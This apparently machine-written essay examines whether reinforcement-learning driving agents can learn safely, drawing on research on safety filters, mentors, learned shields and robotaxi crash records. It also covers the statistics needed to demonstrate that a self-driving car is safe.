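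A car can keep a reliable driving program in charge and let the learned policy take over only where it is probably better. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the learned policy takes over only when the rule-based driver seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. Even a poorly trained policy could then improve the car's driving in a few situations without affecting the rest.

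Zhou and colleagues make this comparison with several value networks, each trained with different random settings and a different random sample of the data. Every network estimates the return from the learned policy's action and from the baseline's. The learned policy acts only if its action's average estimate is at least as high as the baseline's and the share of networks that rate its action higher exceeds a set level. Otherwise the baseline stays in control. With ten networks and a level of 80%, for example, at least nine would have to rate the learned policy's action higher. A separate count keeps the learned policy from acting in situations that hardly appear in the data.

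Zhou and colleagues tested this in simulation on a left turn across oncoming traffic. They report that the combined system outperformed the baseline even when the learned policy had little training, and that it improved with more data. They call this a guarantee, but it depends on the networks correctly estimating which action is better, and networks that learn from similar data can all make the same mistake.

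*Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) describes a more gradual method, which trains several policies with different degrees of caution and uses past data to estimate how confident the car should be in each situation. The car drives more cautiously where it has little data, rather than driving cautiously everywhere and holding up traffic.

A confidence check suits a car that already drives well, because in most situations the car does what its developers have tested. But the check can slow learning where the car most needs to improve, because a learned policy that may act only where it has enough data can't collect its own data about unfamiliar actions. Developers then have to get that data from a simulator, other drivers' recordings or supervised trials.

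## Does an agent have to crash to learn not to?

Supporters of crashing only in simulation think an agent needs collisions to learn to avoid them. Supporters of the other three views assume that it can learn the same lesson from a takeover, a blocked action or a recording of good driving. In theory, an agent can't avoid disaster if it starts with no knowledge and must eventually find the best way to behave. But driving agents can start with some knowledge, and in some simple experiments they have learned to avoid collisions without ever crashing. In those experiments, people supplied the knowledge that the agents would otherwise have gained by crashing.

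### An agent that knows nothing

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. This is true in a simulator that can be reset, but not on a real road. Cohen, Catt and Hutter dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) and asked what happens to an agent that is certain to learn the best behaviour eventually.

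Cohen and colleagues study an agent that is "asymptotically optimal", meaning that the gap between the return it can expect and the best return still available from its current position shrinks to zero over time. It has to achieve this in every world that a computer program could describe, because it can't rule any of them out in advance. They also assume that nothing the agent can do in the real world brings almost perfect rewards forever. They then prove that, for any event, it is certain that either the event will happen or the agent will eventually lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, a loss they call incapacitation. The theorem also applies to events such as the car hitting a pedestrian.

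The proof depends on the possibility that an action that has always failed will succeed next time. Suppose a car has driven into a wall 100 times, always with a terrible result. Someone could still write a program for a world that matches everything the car has seen, but where the 101st crash brings perfect rewards forever. An agent that never tried again would do badly in that world, so an agent that must do well in every world has to try again. The same argument applies to the 102nd crash. The agent therefore keeps trying every course of action in every situation that keeps coming up. If one course of action has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 attempts.

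The theorem is a weak argument that a driving agent has to crash. Its designers can rule out worlds where repeatedly driving into a wall eventually earns a reward, and no carmaker needs a policy that is optimal in every conceivable world. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many crashes to expect or how soon. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving car crashes as a difficulty that one might expect to go away in practice as AI advances. But the theorem does show that for an agent to explore safely, designers have to give it some knowledge in advance or accept that it may never find the best policy.

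The second option can be sensible. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can choose a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 or a doubtful one that gives 0 but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. The agent assigns a 50% chance to this never happening. At the start, testing the doubtful action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a test at step 100 fails, another test would lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent stops testing and may miss a better action forever. For a car, that might mean never discovering that it could safely use slightly smaller gaps in traffic, which seems a small loss.

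### What a mentor changes

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploring to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's habits if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action it currently believes is best.

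They prove that the probability of a handover falls to zero over time, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof works because there is only a limited amount to learn. It assumes that the agent's initial lists of possible worlds and possible mentors include the real ones. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designers must be able to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster.

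In a test on a grid of 100 squares, some squares held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of its steps and, on average over 20 runs, collected more reward than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

A mentor makes exploration safe, but Mentee can still cause a disaster when it isn't exploring, because it may generalize wrongly from what it has seen. A car whose mentor had driven only on dry roads could brake too late on ice without first handing control to the mentor. Cohen and colleagues discuss an earlier, stricter method that lets the agent take an action in a given situation only if the mentor has already taken it there. That works if the number of distinct situations is limited, which isn't the case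 on a road.

Unlike Mentee's mentor, human guardians let the agent act and have to spot its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the human can recognize risky actions as they arise, because it interferes less with the agent. But they point out that a person may avoid some dangerous manoeuvres only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger when an agent begins one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) also relies on requests for help, in a setting where the agent has to act while it is still learning.

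### Why rare crashes are poor teachers

Even if a developer were willing to let an agent crash, crashes would teach it less and less as it improved. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider an agent learning to overtake. A drive without an accident earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well the agent overtakes. A drive that ends in an accident, which happens with probability p, earns −r.

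If an accident has probability p and penalty r, accidents lower the average reward by p × r. When p is one in a million and r is 1,000, that is only 0.001. A reckless policy with ten times as many accidents would lose another 0.009, and could make up for it by completing one more overtake in every hundred. To prevent this, the penalty has to be much larger than 1/p, which is a million here.

But a huge, rare penalty makes the average reward very hard to measure. If every ordinary drive earns 0, the variance of the reward is

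$$\text{Var}(R) = p r^2 - (pr)^2 = p(1-p)\,r^2 \approx p r^2$$

If p is the probability of an accident on one drive and the penalty r for an accident is just 1/p, the variance of the reward is about 1/p. For p of one in a million, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000. Averaging over n drives divides the variance by n, so it takes about a million drives to estimate the average reward to within 1. Accidents lower the average reward by p × r, which is also 1, so the margin of error is as large as their effect. There is also a 37% chance that a million drives will include no accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a penalty larger than 1/p, which would increase the variance further, and their example of an acceptable p is one in a billion.

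Finding out whether a change to the policy has made the car safer takes even more driving. Suppose the change halves an accident rate of one per million drives. By a rough calculation, a developer would need 24 million drives with each version to see a difference of two standard deviations, and would expect 36 accidents in total.

Crashes on the road, like takeovers, become too rare for an agent to learn much from once it drives well. Learning from them can improve a terrible driver to a mediocre one, but reaching safe driving this way is very slow. Cheap simulated driving eases the problem, as do penalties for near misses, which are far more common than accidents.

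Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety shouldn't depend on the reward. They divide the driver into a learned part and a fixed planner. The learned part chooses goals, such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to give way to. The planner then finds a path that suits those goals and obeys hard safety rules, such as staying on the road and away from the predicted paths of other cars. They tried this in simulation on a road where traffic from each side has to merge and cross to the other. The learned part began by imitating human drivers and then improved through self-play. They call the result a demonstration, and give no collision counts or comparison with other methods.

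### Warnings instead of penalties

Vision-language models, which link images to text, are another possible source of knowledge about danger. They have learned from huge numbers of captioned images, so they may recognize a risky scene before anything goes wrong. In *DriveVLM-RL*, one such model compares an overhead view of the road with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. If a detector finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or an animal in the front camera image, a larger model also describes the risk from several recent images. The system turns these outputs into a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the car's maximum speed by it to get a target speed.

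Suppose the maximum speed is 30 km/h and the score falls to 0.2 because a pedestrian is stepping into the road, which lowers the target speed to 6 km/h. The speed part of the reward is 0.4 if the car is going 24 km/h and rises to 1 if it slows to 6 km/h. The agent can therefore learn to brake for pedestrians without hitting one.

The researchers' experiment without collision penalties, in which hitting a pedestrian or rider also didn't end the episode, tests whether such warnings are enough.

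| | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | None, rewards smooth control | Fixed sentences only | Fixed sentences and descriptions of current risks |
| Training episodes with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | 33% | 34% | 27% |
| Training episodes with a vehicle collision | 81% | 17% | 23% |
| Metres per training episode | 1,390 | 1,024 | 865 |
| Collisions per test drive | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
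| Collision speed in tests | 3.9 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 0.7 km/h |

Removing the penalty made little difference to DriveVLM-RL's test results. It averaged 0.20 collisions per test drive with or without the penalty, and completed 57% of its drives with the penalty and 50% without it. This supports the idea that a warning can replace a penalty. But the agent trained without the penalty still hit hundreds of pedestrians and riders during training, and on a real road those collisions would injure people just as badly.

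The agents also still had a reason to avoid other vehicles, because a vehicle collision ended the episode. The remaining rewards were never negative, so the agent lost any reward it could have earned on the rest of the drive. Only the collisions with pedestrians and riders test what an agent learns from warnings alone, and DriveVLM-RL's lead there is small. It also drove the shortest distance per episode. Dividing the share of episodes with such a collision by the distance gives about 0.32 per kilometre for DriveVLM-RL and 0.24 for ChatScene-PPO, which had no warnings. The comparison is rough, because the distances varied widely between seeds and an episode with several collisions counts once. The low collision speed in tests is better evidence that the warnings taught the agent to brake, but it also comes from only three seeds.

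### Driving with the protection switched off

An agent that trains behind a filter or under a guardian might learn to avoid danger, or it might learn to rely on being rescued, as one version of HACO did. Switching off the protection after training is a good way to find out which it has learned.

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) did this with a simulated car that follows another in a single lane. The agent controls only the accelerator and brake, and earns the most reward when it stays two seconds behind. Two rules, called safety cages, can make it brake harder. One divides the gap by the car's own speed, and the other by the speed at which the gap is closing. For example, if the car is doing 20 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car doing 10, the first result is one second and the second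 is two. The first rule then requires at least 50% braking and the second at least 25%, so the car brakes at 50% unless the agent has chosen to brake harder. The agent also loses 0.1 points at every step where it breaks a rule.

Training lasted 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each. An agent without the cages had 30 collisions in that time, and one with the cages had none. The researchers also trained two agents with smaller, deliberately untuned networks. They then tested all four with the cages off:

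| Network | Cages in training | Collisions in 120 test drives | Shortest time gap to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | No | 0 | 1.53 s |
| Large | Yes | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Small | No | 120 | 0 s |
| Small | Yes | 0 | 0.79 s |

In a harder test, another learning agent drove the car in front and earned reward for making the follower come dangerously close. Both large networks kept a safe distance. The small network trained with cages sometimes got close but avoided collisions, while the one trained without them kept crashing.

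This is clear evidence that an agent can learn a simple driving task without a single crash and then do it without protection. The small network learned more behind the cages than from its own collisions. With the large network, crashing seems to have brought no advantage, since both agents ended with about the same reward. Chen and colleagues found the same in their lane-changing study.

But car-following is unusually easy to protect, because two short formulas cover almost everything that can go wrong in one lane. The reward also fell whenever the car got too close, so the agent had a signal of danger even without the cages. Kuutti and colleagues trained another agent with cages but no 0.1-point penalty, and it learned more slowly. They don't report how that agent drove with the cages off, so it isn't clear whether the penalty is what stopped the original agent from relying on them.

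What an agent learns from a correction probably matters too. With its barrier filter off, SOAR-Flow drove more safely in simulation than a version that hadn't learned from the filter's corrections.

### Crashing once

A filter can prevent only the dangers its designers thought of. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that an agent will sometimes cause a catastrophe nobody foresaw, and try to make sure it never causes the same one twice. Their method, ShieldPPO, starts with an empty shield. After each catastrophe, it stores the situation and the action in a table, and the agent can never take that action in that situation again. A fleet can share the table. If there were 1,000 possible fatal mistakes, a fleet that shared each entry immediately would make at most 1,000 in total, however many cars it had.

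Shperberg and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into lava loses 1,000. About 94% of the grids contain no lava, and the rest can have any of a vast number of lava arrangements. The agent can't see the lava and receives only a label for the arrangement, and very rare arrangements share one label. The researchers chose this design so that learning about one arrangement would not help the agent with another.

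ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. It also learned the best route. Ordinary PPO usually learned to stay where it was, probably because it kept making the same mistakes and losing 1,000 points each time. Ten agents sharing one table found the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from ready for a real car. Their table needs exact matches, but no two moments on a road are exactly alike. A neural network could recognize similar situations, but it might also block safe actions or allow an old mistake to be repeated. Someone also has to work out which action caused the crash, since the mistake often comes well before the impact. The researchers suggest replaying the crash backwards in a simulator to find when it became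 unavoidable, or asking experts to investigate, as they do after aviation accidents.

Sharing a table works best for mistakes that many cars would otherwise make. It helps much less in very rare situations, because the same one may never come up again. A dog running into the road is common enough for one car's crash to protect others, but an agent could keep meeting new dangers for as long as it drives.

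## Would near-zero collisions in experiments hold in public traffic?

The experiments with the fewest collisions took place in favourable conditions. A human guardian supervised for an hour or two at a time, a safety filter dealt with traffic that mostly behaved as its model predicted, and a final test might consist of 20 drives. Training in public traffic would last much longer and bring more surprises. Records from test cars and robotaxis show how both supervisors and safety software fail in public traffic. Nothing in those records suggests that the cars were exploring as they drove, so the failures are evidence about the protection itself. A learning agent would probably make greater demands on both supervisors and software.

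### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from sensor data and video. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

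| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Label switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
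| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

The car had been travelling at about 44 mph and hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. At 45 mph, the highest speed Uber allowed in these tests, a car covers more than half a kilometre in that time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

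The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber's poor oversight. Supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the camera facing her, and about five months before the crash the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The NTSB cites evidence of similar complacency in air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. A conscientious safety driver would do much better than this one, so we can't infer from the crash how often such drivers fail. It does show that a developer can't assume the safety driver is watching.

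### Why a better agent can be harder to supervise

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that developers have to consider how often the automation fails together with how well the supervisor copes with those failures. In its simplest form:

$$\text{crashes per km} = \text{failures per km} \times \text{share of failures the supervisor misses}$$

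If the supervisor always missed the same share, every improvement in the agent would make the car safer. But the share may rise as the agent improves. Koopman (2019) explains in a blog post that a supervisor tends to stay alert if the next failure is likely within seconds or minutes. Once failures become infrequent, attention drifts, while the car may still fail often enough to be dangerous. He calls this the "valley of degraded supervision". These invented numbers show how it could work:

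| Agent fails once every | Supervisor misses | Car crashes once every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 failure in 1,000 | 10,000 km |
| 100 km | 1 in 50 | 5,000 km |
| 1,000 km | 1 in 10 | 10,000 km |
| 100,000 km | 1 in 2 | 200,000 km |

The car becomes twice as dangerous between the first row and the second, even though the agent becomes ten times better. Koopman's curves are hypothetical too, so they don't establish how deep the valley is or whether every test programme has one. Establishing that would require measuring how often supervisors miss failures at different stages of development.

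An agent that learned on the road from scratch would pass through all these stages. At first, the car would try to leave the road every few seconds, and Koopman thinks a car in that state has no place on public roads. In the campus experiment, the driver took over often at first and hardly at all by the end, but training lasted less than three hours, so the driver never had to supervise the car through weeks in which almost nothing went wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that continuous oversight is very demanding for operators and makes large-scale use harder.

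Koopman advises making supervision stricter as the agent improves, until the agent is nearly as safe as a human driver. Uber did much of this after the crash. It brought back the second operator and limited time in the driving seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Such an alarm would very likely have detected the Tempe operator looking away on her first lap of the route, more than 20 minutes before the crash. AVSC (2019), a best-practice document from an industry group, includes periodic re-evaluation and retraining of test drivers.

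MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, is more pessimistic and warns that it may not be feasible to introduce automated cars in stages with humans as the fallback. One reason it gives is that drivers lack formal training in the automation, which is less true of professional test drivers. The other is that people need time to work out what is going on, which applies to professionals too.

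### When an alert driver is too late

Suppose a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and press the brake, and the car then slows by 8 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Sideways drift before the supervisor acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 4.2 m | 0.5 m | 4.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 12.1 m | 32.9 m | 1.8 m |

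The last column assumes that the agent has turned the car five degrees away from its lane. At 10 km/h, the car moves less than half a metre sideways before the supervisor reacts. At 50 km/h, it would reach a cyclist one metre to the side in about 0.8 seconds.

Exploration makes this worse because a random swerve gives the supervisor no warning, unlike a pedestrian walking towards the kerb or brake lights coming on several cars ahead. An alert supervisor with both hands on the wheel might respond in less than 1.5 seconds, but at 50 km/h there isn't much time to gain.

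Recent crashes suggest that this also happens with cars that already drive fairly well. Avride runs robotaxis on Uber's platform in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a federal investigation, lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with an operator supervising from the driving seat. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. Some of the cars changed lanes into other vehicles, while others failed to slow for traffic or hit objects that partly blocked the lane. According to Carrier Management (2026), Avride replied that its cars were mostly travelling slowly and that other road users set off many of the events.

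Three months later, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Avride conceded in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), that sudden sideways moves could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively", so inattention can't be the whole explanation. But crash reports leave out the times an operator took over in time, and neither document gives the distance driven, so we can't calculate how often Avride's operators failed to do so.

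Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with human monitors, and the robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in the first eight months (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Using an estimated 800,000 miles of driving, Fortune (2026) calculates a rough rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, which it puts at eight times the human rate.

That comparison is too harsh, because companies also have to report minor contacts. If the 22% share that IIHS considered serious enough to report to police applies here, about three of the 14 crashes would count, or one per 260,000 miles. This is close to the US average of one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles for each vehicle, though three crashes are too few for a reliable rate. The monitors also sat in the front passenger seat (Jacobs, *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers,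 data shows*), so they lacked a driver's access to the wheel and pedals.

Later reports about Tesla conflict. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, describes only two incidents in a month of summer 2026, both involving a human driver who hit a stopped or parked Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter by a critic of the company, argues from the autumn filings that crashes have grown faster than mileage. A single month's crash count, whether high or low, is weak evidence without the distance driven.

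### What a safety filter takes for granted

A filter avoids the guardian's two main weaknesses, boredom and slow reactions, and can respond within a fraction of a second. Its guarantee holds only while the car has detected every obstacle, other road users stay within their modelled behaviour, the tyres grip as expected and the car has a safe fallback.

Uber's car detected the pedestrian in Tempe 5.6 seconds before impact. But whenever its software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. Without that record, it predicted her path as if she were stationary or, when it classified her as a vehicle, travelling along the next lane. A filter that relied on these predictions would have found no conflict until the last second or two, even if its braking calculations were correct.

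The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing, although Uber's operators had met such people and trained for them. The woman was breaking Arizona law by crossing there. Set-based prediction allows only for lawful driving, and if designers applied the same rule to pedestrians, it would have excluded her crossing too. Legal behaviour can also cause trouble when it is unexpected, as the simulated highway tests with cars cutting in showed.

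There is less direct evidence about tyre grip. A car at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but 50 metres if the road is slippery enough to halve that rate. A filter that assumes the full braking rate on the slippery road can approve plans that end in a crash. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). The article doesn't report whether the tyres lost grip, but a braking distance calculated for dry asphalt would not apply in deep water.

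The same article describes two Waymo cars that stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Many filters require every plan to be able to end in a stop, which they treat as safe, but stopping isn't safe in rising water, on a motorway or on a level crossing. Other fallbacks have failed too. Uber relied on the operator in an emergency, and the operator wasn't looking. In the SOAR-Flow tests, the fixed safety controller got past one obstacle and hit the next, even though nothing else on the course was moving.

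Confidence checks, which let a learned policy act only when it seems reliable, can similarly miss errors made with high confidence. According to Avride's filing, its sideways moves came from software that could "execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". A check that blocks only low-confidence actions would have allowed those moves.

The Tempe crash is also the best evidence for filters. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the braking system's radar might interfere with Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later recreated the situation on a closed track with a standard car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. A simple, independent check might therefore have saved the woman's life when the more elaborate system failed.

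### The price of caution

Supporters of filters reply that a car can monitor these assumptions and drive more cautiously when one looks doubtful. It could estimate grip from how its wheels respond, treat any unidentified object as a possible pedestrian, and keep an object's history when its label changes. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep this history and to consider possible jaywalking in its predictions.

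Each precaution makes the car slower or stops it altogether. In the earlier example of a car closing on a slower one, set-based prediction required a gap of about 36 metres for the car to hold its speed for another second. If the filter assumes that its own car may have only half the grip, the gap grows to 61 metres. In busy traffic, other drivers will move into a gap that size, and the car has to drop back again. As a precaution after the floods, Waymo suspended service in Dallas and five other cities.

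False alarms are the other problem. Uber's system delayed braking for one second because its designers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. The system also limited how abruptly braking could build up. Both restrictions made ordinary rides smoother. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's maximum of 0.71 g from the moment it recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18, assuming the brakes reached full force at once. The limit on how abruptly braking could build up would have removed most of that benefit.

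Caution also limits what an agent can learn about small gaps in traffic. Avride's fix, for instance, prevents a lane change whenever the software identifies a potential conflict. This is sensible for a robotaxi, but it would give a learning agent little practice with small gaps.

### How many clean drives are enough

Even if a guardian or filter has a perfect record, the record may be too short to mean much. If each drive independently has probability p of ending in a collision, the chance of n drives without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is

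$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 20 drives the shortcut gives 15% and the exact formula 13.9%. Applied to some of the experiments with no collisions, the exact formula gives these limits:

| Experiment | Clean trials | Collision rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR-Flow vehicle, figure of eight | 20 | 13.9% |
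| SAGE indoor robot | 80 | 3.7% |
| Simulated lane changes under a supervisor program | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| Set-based filter on CommonRoad | 2,000 | 0.15% |

These limits apply only to more trials of the same kind. Twenty drives around the same two stationary obstacles are no evidence of how the car would respond to a child on a scooter. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if all of those trips had been free of collisions, the rule would have allowed a rate of up to about one collision in every 17,000 trips.

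The same calculation works for distance. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer crashes than human drivers, it must cover about three times the average human distance between crashes without having one:

| Event | US average for human drivers | Clean distance needed | Time for one car at 30 mph, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | One per 301,000 miles | 0.9 million miles | 3.4 years |
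| Vehicle in a police-reported injury crash | One per 1.1 million miles | 3.2 million miles | 12 years |
| Fatal crash | One per 91 million miles | 273 million miles | About 1,000 years |

If one crash happens along the way, the required distance grows by more than half, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

The argument goes back to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

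Even if the campus car had no collisions in its two hours or so of training, the rule of three still allows a true rate of up to 1.5 collisions an hour. The average US driver has one police-reported crash in about 10,000 hours. To show that the car's rate is no higher, the experiment would have to run for 30,000 hours without a collision, or 15,000 sessions of the same length. Because a human kept taking over, a record without collisions would reflect the agent and its driver together.

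Waymo has now driven 271 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock called for in 2016, although they specified miles without a death. Analysts can also get answers sooner by counting injury crashes, airbag deployments and near misses, which are much more common than deaths. Avride's 2026 safety review drew on takeovers and near misses as well as crashes. Counting these events works if they have the same causes as fatal crashes, which isn't certain. For example, software that stops scraping parked cars may be no better at recognising a pedestrian at night.

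A later RAND framework distinguishes between artificial settings, public roads with a safety driver, and public roads without one. The distinction matters for a training programme because safety drivers would supervise nearly all its miles. MITRE objects to relying on mileage at all and wants a broader safety framework. Neither the RAND framework nor MITRE's objection lowers the number of miles a developer would need to prove safety by statistics alone.

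### A policy that keeps changing

This arithmetic assumes that the car's policy stays the same throughout the test. Strictly speaking, the count of miles starts again with every policy update. A clean record across several versions still puts an upper limit on their average collision rate, but not on the rate of the latest version, which may have driven only a few miles.

Robotaxi developers already face this problem. Avride's filing lists three software releases between January and March 2026 and a fourth in July. To show that a release matches the human rate of police-reported crashes, Avride would need to drive it 0.9 million miles without one. Its 223 vehicles could cover that distance in about 135 hours each, so a fleet of this size could test a release in a few weeks. To show that a release matches the human rate of fatal crashes, the same fleet would have to drive day and night for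 more than four years, and by then the software would be long out of date.

Developers also can't assume that an update does what they intended. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and gave 17 November as the date by which all of them had the fix. Almost a year later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November, though Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. This doesn't prove that the cars got worse, because they may have had more chances to meet a bus in the months since the fix. But the update evidently didn't solve the problem, even though it targeted one well-defined traffic rule. NHTSA says that automated driving operations evolve and don't fit easily into fixed terms and conditions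 for a vehicle's whole life.

An agent that learns as it drives may change its policy many times an hour, so no version would build up a useful record. Supporters of filters have the best reply, which is to keep the filter fixed while the policy changes and base the safety case on the filter. This saves a lot of testing, since the braking calculations stay the same whatever the agent learns. But a new policy may lead the car into situations where the filter's assumptions are weakest, such as small gaps, wet bends or lanes beside parked vans. In SOAR-Flow's simulated training, what appears to be the same filter let through far more violations with some agents than with others. A filter's clean record with one policy is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with the next.
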